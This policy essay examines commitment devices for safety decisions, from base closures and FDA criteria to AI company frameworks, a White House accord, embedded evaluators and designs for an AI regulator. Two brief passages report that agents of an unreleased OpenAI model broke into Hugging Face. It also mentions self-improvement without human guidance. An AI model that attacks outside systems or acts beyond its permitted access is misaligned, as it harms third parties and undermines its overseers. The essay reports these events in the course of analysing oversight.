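Shutting a military base saves the whole country a little and costs one district a lot, so members of Congress fought hard for their own bases. A 1977 law gave them ways to delay closures, and the Pentagon closed no major base for the next decade. Congress escaped the deadlock by giving up the power to choose bases one by one. Under the procedure it adopted in 1990, after a first attempt in 1988:

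1. The Pentagon publishes its criteria, then a list of bases to close.
2. An independent commission holds hearings and can change the list.
3. The president accepts or rejects the whole list, and can send it back once for revision.
4. The closures go ahead unless Congress rejects the whole list within 45 days. The president can veto that rejection.

Members of Congress agreed to the base-closure procedure before they knew which bases would be on the list. A member could then save a local base only by persuading Congress to save all the others too. The closures would also go ahead unless opponents won a vote to stop them. In 2005 the House voted 324 to 85 against rejecting the list.

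The first four rounds, from 1988 to 1995, closed 97 major bases. This is the most encouraging of the four cases because the closures went ahead even though the bases already existed and whole towns depended on them. But the end of the Cold War had left the military with more bases than it needed, which made closures easier to justify.

Politicians still found ways around the list. In 1995 President Bill Clinton accepted the closure of two large air force depots in California and Texas, but tried to keep much of the work there by giving it to private contractors. Many members of Congress thought he was seeking votes. The procedure also binds Congress for only one round at a time. After 2005 the Pentagon repeatedly asked for another round, and Congress refused.

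### Undoing a commitment

| Device | Who can undo it | How fast | Main cost of undoing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA vaccine criteria | The FDA, possibly under a new commissioner | Days | Public distrust of the vaccine |
| Independent central bank | The legislature, or a leader who can dismiss the governor | Months for a law, a day for a dismissal | Higher expected inflation and borrowing costs |
| Combined nuclear licence | The NRC, on limited grounds | Weeks to years | Lawsuits and delay |
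| Base-closure list | Congress, with the president's agreement or enough votes to override a veto | 45 days; a new law afterwards | Saving every other base on the list |

Congress can also override any of the American devices with a new law, as it did when it exempted the Tellico Dam from the Endangered Species Act. The vaccine criteria were formally the easiest to undo, but they held because weakening them would have damaged public trust in the vaccine that the White House wanted. A company selling an unpopular but profitable product might care less about public trust.

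A commitment that is hard to undo can also prevent officials from correcting mistakes. The Fukushima disaster happened in March 2011, while the NRC was finishing its review of Vogtle. The NRC's chairman, Gregory Jaczko, voted against the licence because it did not require the company to make all the safety improvements prompted by Fukushima before the reactors started. The other four commissioners preferred to handle those improvements separately, and the NRC ordered the first set a month after the vote. It could do so because, even after issuing a combined licence, the NRC can impose new requirements that are necessary for adequate protection of the public.

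The base-closure list was less flexible. The 2005 list included Walter Reed, the army's main hospital in Washington. In 2007 the Washington Post revealed that wounded soldiers were living there in neglected buildings, and some politicians wanted to keep the hospital open while the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan continued. It closed in 2011 as planned. The estimated cost of carrying out the 2005 round rose from $21 billion to about $35 billion, but Congress had no simple way to drop only the closures that were no longer worth the money.

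The FDA could adapt its vaccine guidance much more easily. It issued a new version in February 2021, with advice on vaccines for new variants, and another in May (FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization for Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19* (2021)). It could also have lowered the standard in the same way under pressure.

British law lets the Treasury give the Bank of England instructions on interest rates in extreme economic circumstances. The Treasury must do so publicly, by putting the order before Parliament, and the order lapses after 28 days unless both houses approve it. The government has never used this power.

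## Pre-commitment devices for AI

AI companies wrote the first pre-commitment devices for frontier models. In a safety framework, a company names abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping a novice build a biological weapon, and promises to add safeguards or stop if a model acquires them. The company pays for the model and decides whether to release it, so it is under more direct pressure from the investment than any regulator is.

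### Company safety frameworks

Anthropic's framework, published in September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels and listed the safeguards each level needed. In a passage quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic accepted that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind. OpenAI followed that December with a framework that limited release and development by level of risk (OpenAI, 2023). Both companies have since revised their frameworks.

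| Framework | When the company may proceed | What it may do because of rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | When it has the safeguards for the model's level; otherwise it pauses | Loosen the rules only in an extreme emergency, such as reckless development by a rogue state |
| Anthropic, since February 2026 | When it judges the case for proceeding good enough; it publishes regular risk reports | Carry on despite serious risk, unless it believes it is leading the race |
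| OpenAI, December 2023 | Release if the risk after safeguards is "medium" or lower; further development if it is "high" or lower | No clause |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Release at "high" capability, and development at "critical", only with adequate safeguards | Adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Anthropic (2026) presented the new version of its policy as reinforcing what had worked and making its decisions more transparent. According to Firstpost, the company told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. If Anthropic stopped alone, less careful developers might overtake it.

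Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that the old policy matched each capability level with the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable. The new one relies more on public disclosure. The July version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), provides for risk reports, a safety roadmap and some external review. According to Anthropic's change log, in April the company also let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic, request external reviews and approve the reviewers.

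In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz replied that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and would now rely on arguments it found reasonable. He credited the original policy with getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write frameworks, and with inspiring the frontier AI laws in California and New York. But he noted that Anthropic had changed some requirements when they were inconvenient. In May 2025, for example, it narrowed its security standard to exclude some insiders eight days before releasing the first model that had to meet it.

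It is hard to say how much investment contributed to the February change. Anthropic had announced $30 billion of new funding twelve days earlier, and its investors expected better models. But competition alone could explain the decision, and a company with no new funding would have faced it too. The promise had also never been entirely firm, since a footnote in the October 2024 version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival passed the same danger threshold without similar ones.

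OpenAI attached four conditions to its own clause on rivals. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, then publicly admit the adjustment, judge that it didn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the clause included Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from AI. The conditions should stop OpenAI from copying the least careful developer, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

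In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework again and disclosed that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the "critical" threshold for cyberattacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The 2025 version required OpenAI to halt development of a critical model until it had specified strong enough safeguards. OpenAI has since released Astra. It had good reasons to revise the rules, because it had learned a lot by August, including from its agents' attack on Hugging Face. But when a company rewrites a rule after seeing the test result, outsiders can't easily tell whether the new rule is better or just more convenient for the company.

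California's 2025 law gives frameworks some legal force. A large developer that breaks its own published framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. It can avoid that penalty by rewriting the framework first, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Companies can also keep their stricter promises in a different document. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet its legal duties, and described its main safety framework as including practices that go beyond them. California may be unable to enforce those extra promises.

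### The White House accord

Federal officials have also briefly restricted frontier models. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) recount in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. Officials lifted both restrictions within weeks, after informal talks. This shows that a government can restrict companies even when investors have sunk billions into them. Without a published standard, however, the public can't tell whether the companies removed the danger or merely persuaded officials to relent.

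In an executive order signed on 2 June, President Trump asked developers for early access to advanced models. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reported that the order asked for a month's early access, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. Trump had delayed signing the stricter draft after industry and his former AI adviser David Sacks objected, according to PPC Land. The government kept its framework for reviewing the models confidential, and in September a group of policy advocates urged Trump to publish it (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)).

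On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, lists the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the companies promised internal controls, independent audits and board oversight.

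Reuters reported on 3 December that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027, so the companies may choose their auditors before the standards are settled.

No law enforces the accord, and CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* describes its standards as voluntary. A company that ignored them would risk bad publicity, the president's anger and perhaps the loss of government contracts, but the president could also excuse a company he favoured. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Londoño (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is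 an Innovative Solution*, called the framework a positive step in many ways, although it left questions unanswered.

The accord could still lead to firmer rules. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering giving it legal force. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a self-regulatory body modelled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. Ramzanali and Lenhart object that FINRA works only because it enforces federal law under the supervision of a government agency. Illinois has gone further than the accord by passing a law that will require frontier developers to hire independent auditors.

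### Calls for a slower pace

Some of the people building frontier AI want governments to slow them down. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Dario Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that capabilities should advance more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX backed his call.

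*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a law that would require developers to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and admit independent evaluators to their offices. The government could block training that it judged too risky. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which models build better versions of themselves without human guidance. Amodei opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

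Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, a shorter wait than the proposed law would require. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström considers 14 days wholly inadequate. He supposes, optimistically, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from an extremely dangerous model. Anthropic's wait would then add 84 days in total, compared with 360 to 540 under the proposed law.

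During Amodei's wait, the company could go on selling the new model and running older ones, so a data centre wouldn't sit idle while its owner paid interest, as it would if a permit were late. The company would mainly lose ground to rivals, which is why Amodei wants a law that binds them all. Investors don't seem to have minded the voluntary steps. Reuters reported that Anthropic's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose about 8% in early trading on the news, though a single morning's price is weak evidence.

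The waiting period should be easier to keep than a ban on release because it threatens little of the money already spent. For the same reason, it protects the public only from models that speed up AI research. A power to block training would prevent more kinds of harm. It would apply before the company had paid for the training run, though usually after it had built the data centre.

### The charge of regulatory capture

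Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. Amodei acknowledged in his September essay that Anthropic's support for regulation had drawn this accusation before. Strict rules can burden smaller rivals most, as Dickinson warned. A $20 million audit adds 2% to a $1 billion training budget but 20% to a $100 million one.

The charge of seeking protection from competitors fits some parts of Amodei's plan better than others. Audits and embedded evaluators have fixed costs that a large company can bear more easily. The waiting period, however, applies to whichever company has just trained a much stronger model, so it slows the leader and gives others time to catch up. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages in which Amodei also asks that states remain free to pass stricter laws and that compliance not shield companies from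 lawsuits. A company seeking only protection from competitors would have little reason to ask for either.

Other critics have the opposite worry, that developers will set limits too loose to matter. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but questions whether the industry should regulate itself. When he wrote, Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to go public. Both objections are reasons for someone other than Anthropic to write the details of the law, not reasons to have no law.

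### Evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026, *An update on independent evaluators* announced that Anthropic had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic compared them to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. It can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but cannot veto the reports. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

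In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements in November with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. A delay could matter more than a redaction, since a warning published after a model's release can't influence that release.

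Evaluators can discover a danger before a company has an incentive to disclose it, and their reports make it harder for the company to change a standard quietly. But unlike bank examiners, who work for a government agency with legal powers over banks, METR can only publish its findings. A company can also decline to renew an evaluator's access, which gives evaluators a reason to stay on good terms with it. Even examiners with legal powers can be too deferential to the banks they supervise, as David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, found when he reviewed the New York Federal Reserve's bank supervision in 2009.

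### Six designs for an AI regulator

The evidence from drugs, nuclear plants and public works suggests several ways to protect a future safety decision from investment pressure, each of which interrupts the pressure at a different point.

| Design | Link it breaks | Who could undo it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety review before investors finance a large data centre or training run | Companies spend the money before officials decide | Legislators, or an agency that lets work start early | Delay, and decisions based on weaker evidence |
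| Legal bar on weighing past spending | Officials count the investor's loss against refusal | Officials, by weighing it silently | Little delay, but some lawsuits |
| Criteria published before test results | Officials lower the standard once they know the result | Whoever wrote the criteria | An outdated rule may block a safe model |
| Staged release | Users and businesses come to depend on a model | The developer, or an agency under pressure | Most users get the benefits later |
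| Separate agencies for investment and safety | Officials' reputations depend on the project | Congress, or a president who can dismiss the agency's leaders | Duplicated work, and perhaps too much caution |
| Funding that does not depend on approvals | Refusals or long reviews cut the agency's income | Legislators, in the next budget | Taxes or a levy on developers |

### Review before the money is spent

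Early review removes the most pressure, but officials know least at that stage. Suppose the earlier plant, which costs 10 to build and yields 12, has an expected harm of 7, with a 40% chance that the harm is 1 and a 60% chance that it is 11. If officials decide only after construction, they approve the plant in both cases, since 12 is more than 11. Society then loses 5 on average.

Now suppose the law lets investors spend only 0.5 until a test has shown how dangerous the plant is:

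- If the harm is 1, the investors build the rest and society gains 12 − 10 − 1 = 1.
- If the harm is 11, finishing the plant would cost another 9.5. Even an official who ignores sunk costs refuses, because 12 − 9.5 − 11 is −8.5. Society loses only the 0.5 already spent.

The average result is 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.1, a gain instead of a loss of 5. An investor who receives 11 of the 12 also expects to gain 0.1, so the rule doesn't deter the project.

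The test has to come early, because once the investors have spent more than 9, finishing costs less than 1 and a rational official approves even the dangerous plant. The test also has to be accurate. If it wrongly passes one dangerous plant in ten, the average result falls to −0.41, which is worse than building nothing but still much better than −5. Even with a perfect test, a delay that reduced the safe plant's value by more than 0.25 would turn the average gain into a loss.

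For AI, the main difficulty is judging models accurately in advance. Developers can test smaller models and estimate what a larger one will be able to do, but the estimate may be wrong. A data centre can also train many models over its life, so officials can't judge all of them before construction. They could still check whether the site will be secure against theft and whether inspectors will be able to monitor large training runs there. They could then review each unusually large training run before it starts.

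Another reason to act before training is that once a dangerous model exists, others may never be able to confirm that its developer has deleted every copy. Barnett points out that a developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but only a few to run it. A nuclear regulator can shut a finished reactor and see that it is off, but an AI regulator that waits until a model is finished may have no equally reliable way to refuse it.

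### Rules about money and evidence

A rule against considering past spending, like the one both sides accepted in the Fermi 1 case, would help against officials who commit the sunk cost fallacy. It wouldn't solve time inconsistency, because even an official who ignores past spending would approve the finished plant in the original example. Officials would refuse it only if the law made them judge the plant as if nobody had built it. Legislators would be tempted to repeal such a law the first time it closed something expensive.

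Publishing criteria before anyone knows the test results is easier, and the FDA kept its vaccine criteria for several weeks even though the president wanted them weakened. But whoever writes a criterion can rewrite it, as the companies' frameworks show. One remedy is to let regulators tighten a criterion at any time but apply a looser one only to models whose training hasn't started. A company would then gain nothing by lobbying for a looser criterion for a model it had already trained. A badly written rule would delay some safe models, so the law might need to let an independent panel publicly grant exceptions. Legislators could still change the law, as the EU did when it moved the dates for its duties on high-risk AI systems.

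Staged release lets officials learn from a small group of users before millions depend on a model. But the Makena case shows that even limited approval can be hard to withdraw once a company is earning money from it. Permission for each stage should therefore expire unless the regulator renews it, so that stopping requires no new decision. An expiry date is also a deadline, however, and the drug studies give some reason to fear that regulators will rush their decisions to meet it. Staged release also can't prevent harm that occurs before release, such as the break-in at Hugging Face by an OpenAI model that hadn't been released to anyone.

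### Independent officials

Congress separated promotion from regulation in nuclear power when it abolished the Atomic Energy Commission. AI policy in the United States is bringing the two together. The Commerce Department houses both the Investment Accelerator, which courts large investors, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models. If the testers moved to another agency, they would no longer work for a department with a reputation for dealmaking to protect. The move wouldn't protect them from the White House unless the law also limited the president's power to dismiss them. The recent history of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission suggests that such a limit is important.

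Ramzanali and Lenhart propose an expert agency that would enforce rules on safety testing, transparency, competition and data protection. Combining these tasks would build expertise, and the agency would have no duty to attract investment. But an agency that hears mostly about dangers might give too little weight to the patients or businesses that a new model could help. It could avoid this by publishing an estimate of the benefits lost through each delay, as long as a different office made the safety finding.

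The agency would also need income that it keeps whether it approves or refuses. The FDA's application fees already work this way. Congress could fund an AI regulator through a levy on all large developers, based on their spending. A 0.1% levy on the roughly $745 billion that the biggest technology companies expect to invest in 2026 would raise about $745 million. The agency would still have a mild interest in the industry's growth, but Congress could remove most of it by fixing the levy's total for several years at a time.

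Outside auditors need similar protection. Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor, and one who delays a profitable model may lose the client. California will soon designate and oversee organisations that verify AI risks, according to Ramzanali and Lenhart. If a state also assigned an auditor to each developer, at the developer's expense, companies could no longer choose lenient ones.
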